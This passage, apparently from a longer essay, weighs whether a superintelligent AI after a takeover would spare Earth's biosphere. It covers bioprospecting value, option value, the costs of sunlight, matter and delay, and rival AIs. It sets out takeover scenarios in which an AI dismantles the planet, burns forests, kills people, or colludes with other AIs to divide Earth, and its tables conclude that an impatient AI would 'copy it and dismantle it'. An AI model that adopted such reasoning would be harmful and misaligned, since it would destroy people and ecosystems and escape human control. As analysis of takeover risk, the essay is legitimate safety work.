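Search order mattered so little because, with Rausser and Small's numbers, 63% of searches go through all the land and find nothing. An extra hectare is then valuable mainly because it adds another chance of success, whether it is searched early or late.

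Costello and Ward then collected published figures for each assumption and averaged over the combinations. They put the richest region's land at $1.23 per hectare, or $14 if companies know which species are promising and test those first. The most favourable combination gave $300. These estimates are a better guide than Rausser and Small's $9,177, because Rausser and Small set their testing cost so that the worst land would be worth nothing, and they say they were not trying to produce rigorous estimates.

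### Keeping a fraction of nature

These figures all value one more hectare or species, which is the scale at which people usually make these decisions. A superintelligence might decide about the whole planet at once. Resources for the Future makes the same distinction and says that biodiversity as a whole has no substitute.

In the first example, where 1 species in 1,000 has the drug, the ten-thousandth species is worth less than $5, but all 10,000 together are worth almost the full $100 million. An AI that destroyed half of them would lose less than 1% of that total value.

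Simpson, Sedjo and Reid's figures give a less extreme result. A search of 250,000 species has a 95% chance of finding its target drug, and a search of half as many has a 78% chance. By the fourth-root rule, a sixteenth of the land would support half the species. An AI could therefore clear about 94% of the land and still find most of the drugs it would have found. This applies the rule well beyond the regions where biologists have tested it, but an AI could probably still get most of the molecular information from a modest share of the area.

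Land becomes much more valuable for bioprospecting when few species remain. Costello and Ward calculate that if only 62,500 plant species survived, their average estimate for the richest land would rise from $1.23 to $700 per hectare. They suggest that bioprospecting might work as a last line of defence after a mass extinction. This would give an AI clearing the planet a reason to stop before it had destroyed everything, perhaps leaving a few reserves.

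Drug company profits also understate what the AI could gain. In *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, Simpson and Craft (1996) also counted the benefit to patients, and allowed for drugs that partly replace one another. They valued one more species at about $33,000 and a hectare of western Ecuador at $2,888. Losing a quarter of the world's species would cost $111 billion, about 0.4% of annual world output at the time. They call these order-of-magnitude estimates. They are probably a fairer comparison than company profits, because a superintelligence would count the whole benefit of a discovery to its own goals.

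The AI might also run far more searches and discount the future far less. In Simpson, Sedjo and Reid's model, the value of land rises in proportion to the number of searches per year and falls in proportion to the discount rate. An AI that ran a thousand times as many searches a year and had a discount rate of 0.1% would value the $21 hectare at about $2 million. This is the strongest case for conservation that these models support. But it assumes that the AI will have equally valuable new questions every year forever and will keep needing wild species to answer them. Both assumptions might be false for a mature superintelligence.

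### Which species to keep

An AI that kept only part of nature would have to choose the part. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998), worked out a rule for people in the same position. Noah's ark has limited room, which stands for a limited conservation budget. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation priorities when species interact*, write out the score that Noah should give each species:

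score = (D + U) × ΔP ÷ C

D is how distinct the species is from the others, and U is how much Noah values it directly, for its usefulness or its looks. ΔP is the increase in its chance of survival if it is protected, and C is the cost of protecting it. Noah takes the species with the highest scores until the ark is full.

An AI that wanted only information could set U to zero, which people rarely do. Weitzman remarks in *What to Preserve* that when people want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity, they often mean that it is beautiful or majestic. An AI using the rule this way would give little weight to those qualities, and might prefer to save a drab worm with no close relatives.

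Weitzman compares species to libraries and their genes to books, some of which are in more than one library. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) describes an odd result of this approach. If Noah can raise one species' chance of survival from 99% to 100%, or another's from 1% to 2%, at the same cost, he should help the one that is nearly safe.

To see why, suppose that each library has 50 unique books, and that both have copies of another 50. Securing the safer library saves, on average, half a unique book and nearly half a shared one, for a total of 0.995 books. Helping the endangered library also saves half a unique book, but almost no shared books, because copies will almost certainly survive in the safer library, so the total is only 0.505 books.

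The best plan in Weitzman's model is also extreme. Noah protects some species as fully as he can and leaves the rest unprotected, with at most one species partly protected. If an AI's costs worked the same way, it would choose a few intact reserves over a slightly damaged planet. The result assumes that each extra bit of safety costs the same as the last, which is often untrue for species that are already nearly safe.

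Courtois and colleagues point out that the rule ignores how species affect one another, so it suits gene banks and zoos better than forests. They add these effects to the score. Suppose a predator has a D + U of 11 and its prey 10, with equal costs and equal gains from protection. The predator comes first under Weitzman's rule. Now suppose each percentage point added to the prey's chance of survival adds half a point to the predator's, while each point added to the predator's takes a fifth of a point from the prey's. The prey then scores 14.1 and the predator 8.2, because saving the prey helps both.

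This is an argument for protecting whole food webs if the AI wants its species alive in the wild. If frozen samples are enough, the original rule works well, because they don't depend on one another for food. Recording a species would also change its score, since once the AI had sequenced it, only what the sequence left out would still count towards D.

### Waiting before destroying

In the models so far, the AI knows the odds. But it may instead expect to learn later whether a forest matters, which can make waiting worthwhile. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible development can be a mistake even when its average payoff looks better, if the developer would have learned something useful by waiting. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

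Suppose an AI plans two centuries ahead and could replace a forest with computers that produce 10 units per century of whatever the AI wants. There is a 20% chance that the forest contains information worth 80 units in the second century, and an 80% chance that it contains nothing useful. By the end of the first century, the AI will know which.

| Plan | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
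| Destroy the forest now | 10 + 10 | 20 |
| Keep it for both centuries | 20% × 80 | 16 |
| Wait a century, then decide | 20% × 80 + 80% × 10 | 24 |

If the AI had to commit today, it would destroy the forest, because destroying it is worth 20 and keeping it is worth only 16. Waiting is better than either, because the AI can learn whether the forest is useful and keep it only if it is. This chance to learn raises the value of sparing the forest for now from 16 to 24, so the option value is 8.

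The result depends on the AI being unsure. If it put the chance of useful information below 1 in 7, it would do better to destroy the forest at once. Even if it waited, four times out of five it would destroy the forest a century later. If it could answer the question from a small sample, it would need to spare only the sample.

Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) appeals to option value in an open letter asking future AI systems to spare humanity and the ecosystems it depends on. The letter is an update of one from 2023 by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller, and Chakrabarti hopes it will end up in AI training data. Chakrabarti argues that an AI planning to turn planet-sized masses into computing power should expect to learn much more than it knows now, and should therefore keep its options open. The request is partly for a delay, perhaps of hundreds of years.

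The letter concedes that an AI might be able to bring an ecosystem back after destroying it, but says this would probably be costly, and that the cost of preservation "might be lower than elimination followed by resurrection". It asks an AI that is determined to go ahead to first make sure it can restore the Earth to its earlier state.

Chakrabarti gives no figures for this comparison, and the comparison makes preservation look better than it should. The AI would have to restore the forest only if it turned out to want it back, which happens one time in five in the example above. It could destroy the forest now, collect its 10 units, and restore the forest a century later if the information proves valuable. This beats waiting unless restoration costs more than 50 units, five times what the AI earns from the land in a century.

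If the valuable information was in a fungus that nobody had catalogued, though, the AI couldn't restore it at any price, because it would have no record to work from. The letter would be stronger if it said this.

Chakrabarti admits in the letter that the AI will probably already know these arguments and be able to refute them, and calls the whole project likely quixotic.

### As prediction improves

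Nature has supplied a large share of human medicine. In 1997 Resources for the Future reported that nearly a quarter of prescription medicines in the United States contained active ingredients from plants. Costello and Ward found estimates from 2002 and 2004 that 14% to 40% of newly approved drugs came from natural sources, with about 25% being typical. These figures are old, and they may overstate how many drugs the world would have lacked without wild species, because chemists might have found some of them another way.

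Companies can now also use AI to find drugs. In 2026, rentosertib, a drug found with AI, entered a Phase 3 trial, the stage at which researchers test a drug on large groups of patients before seeking approval. One drug in a trial doesn't show that companies can do without nature. People who design drugs by computer still need to know some biology, though mostly human biology, because the drugs have to work in a living body.

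Rausser and Small's model is useful here, even though their numbers were not. An AI that could predict which organisms were promising would search much more efficiently, and those organisms would become more valuable. But Rausser and Small prove that raising the chance that one lead succeeds lowers the value of every other lead. Better prediction would therefore concentrate nature's value in a few organisms and give the AI less reason to keep the rest.

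The AI's own designs also compete with wild species. In the earlier example, the promising species was worth $99,000 when the alternatives worked one time in 1,000, and $9,000 when they worked one time in 100. If the AI's designs worked one time in 10, the species would be worth nothing for that search. This has arguably already happened for some tasks. For example, nearly all of EDEN's bacteria-killing proteins worked. Wild species may remain the better source for much longer on tasks where nobody knows what a working molecule would look like.

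Prediction also reduces what the AI can learn from each species, because reading a gene teaches it nothing if it can already predict what the gene does. But a small error rate can still leave a lot to learn. Ten million species with 20,000 genes each have 200 billion genes in total, so an AI that predicted 99% of them correctly would still be wrong about two billion. Many of those errors would repeat the same mistake, and correcting most of them would probably never affect anything the AI did, so their number alone isn't enough to justify preserving the biosphere.

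These models fit molecular information much better than historical information. A company that wants caffeine doesn't need the tea plant once it has coffee. But coffee and tea evolved the ability to make caffeine separately, which is evidence of how often the same trait evolves independently. An AI trying to predict what had evolved on other planets would want to know about both plants, although it might need only their genomes.

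## What would leaving the biosphere alone cost?

An AI that leaves the biosphere alone gives up some sunlight, some matter and some time. Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison. The Earth contains about half the rock and metal in the inner Solar System, but it catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that expected to settle billions of galaxies might consider the loss of one planet negligible.

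### Sunlight

The Earth's share of sunlight is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance. The Earth's radius r is about 6.4 million metres and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so

share = πr² ÷ 4πd² = r² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky got his figure of $77 by taking the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. He also points out that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food would take much more energy, but an AI could keep people alive on far less light than the forests and oceans use.

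The gap in a Dyson swarm would have to be larger than the formula suggests, because the Sun is over a hundred times as wide as the Earth and light from its whole disc has to get through. If the collectors orbited at Mercury's distance, the gap would let out about 14 millionths of the Sun's light, some 30,000 times as much as the Earth catches. The AI could recover nearly all of the surplus by putting more collectors farther out.

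A gap in the swarm would also overheat the Earth unless the AI aimed its waste heat elsewhere, for example out of the plane in which the planets orbit. Otherwise, the Earth would receive about twice its usual energy, from ordinary sunlight plus the infrared from a swarm inside its orbit. Redirecting the heat would complicate the design, but probably not by much compared with building the swarm.

### Rock and metal

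The loss of usable matter looks much larger. Turchin notes that the Earth makes up half of the easily accessible solid material in the inner Solar System. Venus has 82% of the Earth's mass, Mars 11% and Mercury 6%, while the whole asteroid belt has about 0.04%.

But a swarm of collectors wouldn't need the Earth. A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> square metres, and Mercury alone could supply nearly 8 kilograms of material per square metre. Solar panels for spacecraft can weigh less than that.

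As Turchin says, the Earth's strong gravity also makes it an awkward place to mine for use in space. Taking the whole planet apart would require about 2.5 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, or a week of the Sun's entire output. That averages 42 megajoules per kilogram, nearly as much as burning a kilogram of petrol releases. Mercury would take about an eighth as much per kilogram. An AI would therefore probably start with Mercury, the Moon and the asteroids, and turn to the Earth only when it wanted more than they could supply.

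Nearly all of the Earth's matter lies far below anything alive. Suppose an AI moved the land ecosystems into space habitats, using 20 tonnes of soil, air, water and shielding per square metre. Moving all 150 million square kilometres of land this way would take about 1/2,000,000 of the Earth's mass, or about 1/4,000 if the AI moved the oceans too. But the move would disturb the ecosystems, and many species would probably not survive it. It would be a compromise for an AI that wanted both living organisms and the planet's matter.

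### Burning the forests

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives a reason to use living things as fuel. He says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he notes that he is quoting this from memory and hasn't done the calculation in years.

It holds up well. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, took a census of all the kingdoms of life. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, lists their total as about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry plant matter is about half carbon and releases nearly 20 megajoules per kilogram, so each kilogram of carbon stands for almost 40 megajoules:

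5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> kg × 4 × 10<sup>7</sup> J/kg ≈ 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules

Spread over the land, where most of the biomass is, that comes to around 130 megajoules per square metre. The ground receives about 17 megajoules of sunlight per square metre on an average day. Burning everything would release about as much energy as eight days of sunlight, close to Soares's figure of ten. This estimate leaves out the energy needed to cut and dry the wood, and a power station would turn only part of the heat into electricity.

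The AI could burn the forests only once, and the value of the 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules released would depend on when it did so. That energy would run an AI using humanity's present supply of 20 terawatts for more than thirty years, but an AI that had enclosed the Sun would collect as much in about 50 microseconds. Even before then, an AI might have a better fuel in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. Fusing the oceans' deuterium would release nearly a billion times as much energy as burning the forests. Burning them would therefore be worthwhile mainly for an AI that needed energy soon and didn't yet have fusion.

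### Time

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under Soares's post that the energy in the biosphere was "a rounding error". He thought sparing people would mainly delay an AI, which would have to build factories more slowly to avoid wrecking the climate. He guessed the delay would be "more like a month than a year", or only hours or days if AI developed as fast as Yudkowsky and Soares's institute seemed to expect. He estimated that the extra resources an AI could get by killing everyone were between a billionth and a trillionth of the total.

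Ryan Greenblatt reached similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. But this might not help nature, because an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive could put them in shelters and boil the oceans. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive, though he thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Keeping people only as uploads, or digital copies of their minds, might take about a trillionth.

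A commenter questioned whether sparing the Earth would delay an AI so little. The AI could start on a Dyson swarm at once if it used materials from the Earth, whereas starting on the Moon and then Mercury might involve delays that are hard to avoid. Greenblatt answered that doing more of the growth in space should add less than three years, and probably less than one.

That seems plausible, although nobody has tried it. If the AI limited its power use on Earth to 1% of the sunlight the planet absorbs, its waste heat would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, plus whatever the extra water vapour added. It could still use sixty times as much power as humanity does now. One terawatt, used with perfect efficiency, could lift more than a million tonnes a day out of the Earth's gravity. So the AI could probably launch its first space factories well before reaching that limit, and the delay would depend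 mostly on how fast those factories multiplied.

To convert a delay into a loss of resources, one needs to know how fast the universe is moving out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light sent from here today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. This radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, the fraction lost each year is three times the fraction by which the radius shrinks:

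yearly loss = 3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, which is about three galaxies a year out of roughly 20 billion. The proportion is nearly the same for spacecraft that travel well below the speed of light.

| Delay | Whose estimate it matches | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Greenblatt's trillionth for uploads | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.02 |
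| 1 month | Greenblatt's probable limit for people | 1 in 66 billion | 0.3 |
| 1 year | Greenblatt's probable limit for the Earth | 1 in 5.5 billion | 3 |
| 3 years | Greenblatt's outer limit for the Earth | 1 in 1.8 billion | 9 |
| 1 million years | none | 1 in 5,500 | 3 million |

The figures for preserving the Earth therefore fit together, since even a three-year delay costs less than a billionth.

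On this scale, the planet hardly matters. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, the AI loses nearly 10,000 stars for every second it waits. It would lose about as much by giving up the Sun forever as by waiting a ten-thousandth of a second. Soares suggested that the energy from burning the biosphere might let an AI reach extra galaxies before they moved out of reach. If the AI already had the Sun's full output, and only a lack of energy was delaying it, burning the biosphere would save it 50 microseconds and gain it about half a star.

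The loss from delay could be smaller than these figures. Ord warns that they depend on the standard model of cosmology, and that the limits might not apply if the expansion of space is not accelerating. An AI might also have good reason to wait, since Ord says a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster, or a successful launch more likely, by one part in five billion. If the AI was going to spend several years designing better probes anyway, it could move its industry off the Earth in the meantime, and sparing the biosphere might not delay it at all.

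### When a tiny price is still too high

Yudkowsky accepts that the fraction is tiny, but argues that an AI with no interest in the Earth still won't give it up, any more than Arnault will give away $77. He meant the comparison only as an answer to the argument that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth's share.

He also considers whether the Earth could offer something in return. Arnault would buy a biscuit for $77 only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, a superintelligence could get the biosphere's information from a digital record using fewer resources than preserving the biosphere would take, so the biosphere could offer only the information that the record leaves out.

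Christiano instead concludes from the same small numbers that the slightest preference for or against keeping people would outweigh the resources gained by killing them. He says that most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many odd goals, including preserving the environment. Spending on protected areas is already about 0.02% of the world's output, which is 200,000 times a billionth. Christiano thinks AIs could easily end up with a small concern of this kind, since preferences form in messy ways.

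But a small concern for the biosphere can mean two things. An AI might be willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep the biosphere, in which case Greenblatt's figures suggest that the biosphere survives. Or it might value the biosphere at a fixed amount, such as a thousand stars. That is a large amount to an AI that hasn't left the Solar System, but once the AI can reach billions of galaxies, it would refuse to wait even a second to keep something it values at a thousand stars.

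An example from a commenter on Redwood Research's notes shows how easy it is to confuse giving up the Solar System with delaying expansion. The commenter imagines an AI that gains 1,000 units of value from each star it uses and loses one unit for each person it kills, and thought it would slow its expansion slightly to avoid killing eight billion people. Those deaths would lose the AI eight billion units, the value of eight million stars. Since delay would lose it nearly 10,000 stars a second, it would wait only about fourteen minutes to prevent them. It would let people keep the Solar System, but it wouldn't accept a month's delay to save them.

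Whether an AI would accept the delay depends on how its concern grows with its wealth, which nobody knows. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or from the prospect of trade. The commenter with the fourteen-minute AI wouldn't go above 10–15%. This disagreement matters much more than whether the delay would be a month or a year. Both guesses are about people, and the figures for forests might be lower.

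An AI with no affection for nature could still keep the biosphere for what it might learn, because it would give up so little that even very unlikely benefits count. If keeping the biosphere improved the AI's chance of surviving an encounter with aliens by one part in five billion, that would justify a year's delay. But unlikely harms count too, such as the chance that something evolving on Earth might one day interfere with the AI's plans. Turchin replies that the two sides are not equal, since an AI that spares people can still kill them later, but one that kills them can't undo it. The same is true of ecosystems, which is a fair reason to lean towards keeping them. But nobody can estimate such benefits and harms to ten decimal places, and a superintelligence might find it hard too.

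### Impatience

All the estimates smaller than a billionth assume that the AI cares as much about the distant future as about next year. Greenblatt says a small motive might not be enough if the AI is effectively impatient, so that waiting a month reduces the value it gets by much more than one part in a million.

An AI that discounts the future by just 0.0012% a year would lose one millionth of everything it values by waiting a month. People who assess public projects often use much higher rates, of several per cent. At 5% a year, the AI would lose almost 5% of everything it values by waiting a year, about 260 million times as much as a perfectly patient AI would lose.

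Impatience also changes which resources matter. Distant galaxies take millions or billions of years to reach, so an AI that discounts at 5% gives them practically no weight. It cares about what it can do in the next few decades, mostly with materials from the inner Solar System. The Earth is about half of those materials, so it could be the most valuable thing an impatient AI can get, even though it is almost worthless to a patient one. The impatient AI might also want the thirty years of energy in the forests.

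Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would be less likely to take over. Much of what it wanted might lose its value before it won, and it would have more reason to accept a deal with people instead. That makes such an AI less likely to decide what happens to the biosphere, but it doesn't help the biosphere if the AI does take over.

### Rivals

Competition can make even a patient AI hurry. Christiano points out that expanding a couple of days sooner barely changes the total resources AIs can eventually get, but it can greatly affect how they divide them. He considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

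Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every year, and end up with resources in proportion to their size at the end of the race. One pauses to protect the Earth while the other keeps growing.

| Length of the pause | Final share of the AI that paused | Loss compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | none |
| 1 month | 48.6% | 3% |
| 1 year | 33.3% | 33% |

A lone patient AI that pauses for a month loses one part in 66 billion of its resources, but an AI with a rival loses 3%, about two billion times as much. If industry doubled every month instead, the AI with a rival would lose a third of its resources. If the larger AI could destroy the smaller one, an AI that paused even briefly might lose everything.

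An AI that paused to spare the biosphere might not save it, because a rival could strip the Earth in the meantime. Greenblatt similarly argues that even if some AIs have no interest in rapid growth, those that do will expand quickly unless the others make an agreement with them or fight them. An AI that wanted to protect the Earth would then also have to spend resources guarding it.

An agreement would avoid most of this loss. If both AIs paused for a month, neither would fall behind, and each would lose only the one part in 66 billion. They would need some way to check that the other had paused, but superintelligences may be good at that. An agreement would protect the biosphere only if at least one of the AIs wanted it enough to bargain for it. A reader of Soares's post remarked that several AIs could instead agree to share the proceeds of dismantling the biosphere and leave humanity out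 of the negotiations.

Greenblatt also mentions that people and organizations are bad at carrying out very small priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these need few resources, because somebody still has to remember and arrange them. An AI might likewise prefer a living Earth but fail to arrange its protection. He thinks this is plausible but unlikely, since an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better than people at handling small tasks.

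### The break-even point

An AI that can copy the biosphere doesn't have to choose between keeping everything and losing everything. It should compare leaving nature alone with making the best copy it can. Making a copy also takes time, so what matters is the difference between the two costs:

keep living nature if (value of living nature − value of the best copy) > (cost of leaving it alone − cost of making the copy)

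Suppose that sparing the biosphere would delay an AI by a year, while copying it before dismantling it would delay the AI by only a month. Suppose also that the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of learning something from living nature that it couldn't learn from the copy, and that this would improve its results by 0.1%. The expected benefit of keeping nature is then an improvement of one part in a billion.

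| | Patient AI | AI that discounts at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a year's delay | 1.8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 4.8% |
| Cost of a month's delay | 0.15 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.4% |
| Extra cost of leaving nature alone | 1.7 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 4.4% |
| Expected benefit beyond the copy | 10 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 10 × 10<sup>−10</sup> or less |
| Better choice | Keep nature | Copy it and dismantle it |

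The patient AI gains about six times as much as it loses by keeping nature. It should keep nature as long as the chance of a useful discovery is better than about one in six million. The impatient AI should choose the copy even if it is certain of the discovery, because it would gain only 0.1% by keeping nature and lose 4.4%.

The impatient AI might still keep a small part of nature. If protecting a few sealed and cooled reserves delayed it by only one day, it would lose about 0.013%. The reserves would be worth that loss if they had better than a 13% chance of supplying the same discovery soon. Because a modest amount of land could hold a large share of the species, reserves might give such an AI most of what it could hope to learn.

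The month allowed for copying may be too short. Ten million species are hard to find, and some of what an AI could learn from them appears only over years or decades. A patient AI that wanted a thorough record would have to keep the biosphere alive while it made one, so it would accept most of the delay anyway. It might then give up little more by leaving nature alone than by copying it properly.

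An AI also gives up less by leaving the biosphere alone as time passes. Nearly all of the patient AI's loss comes from the early years, when its industry is still on or near the Earth and any delay holds up everything that follows. Turchin similarly expects an AI to be most dangerous when it is young, because the Earth becomes less important to it as it gathers resources elsewhere. An AI that had already spread to other stars would gain only one more planet by dismantling the Earth, so even a slight interest in living things could stop it.
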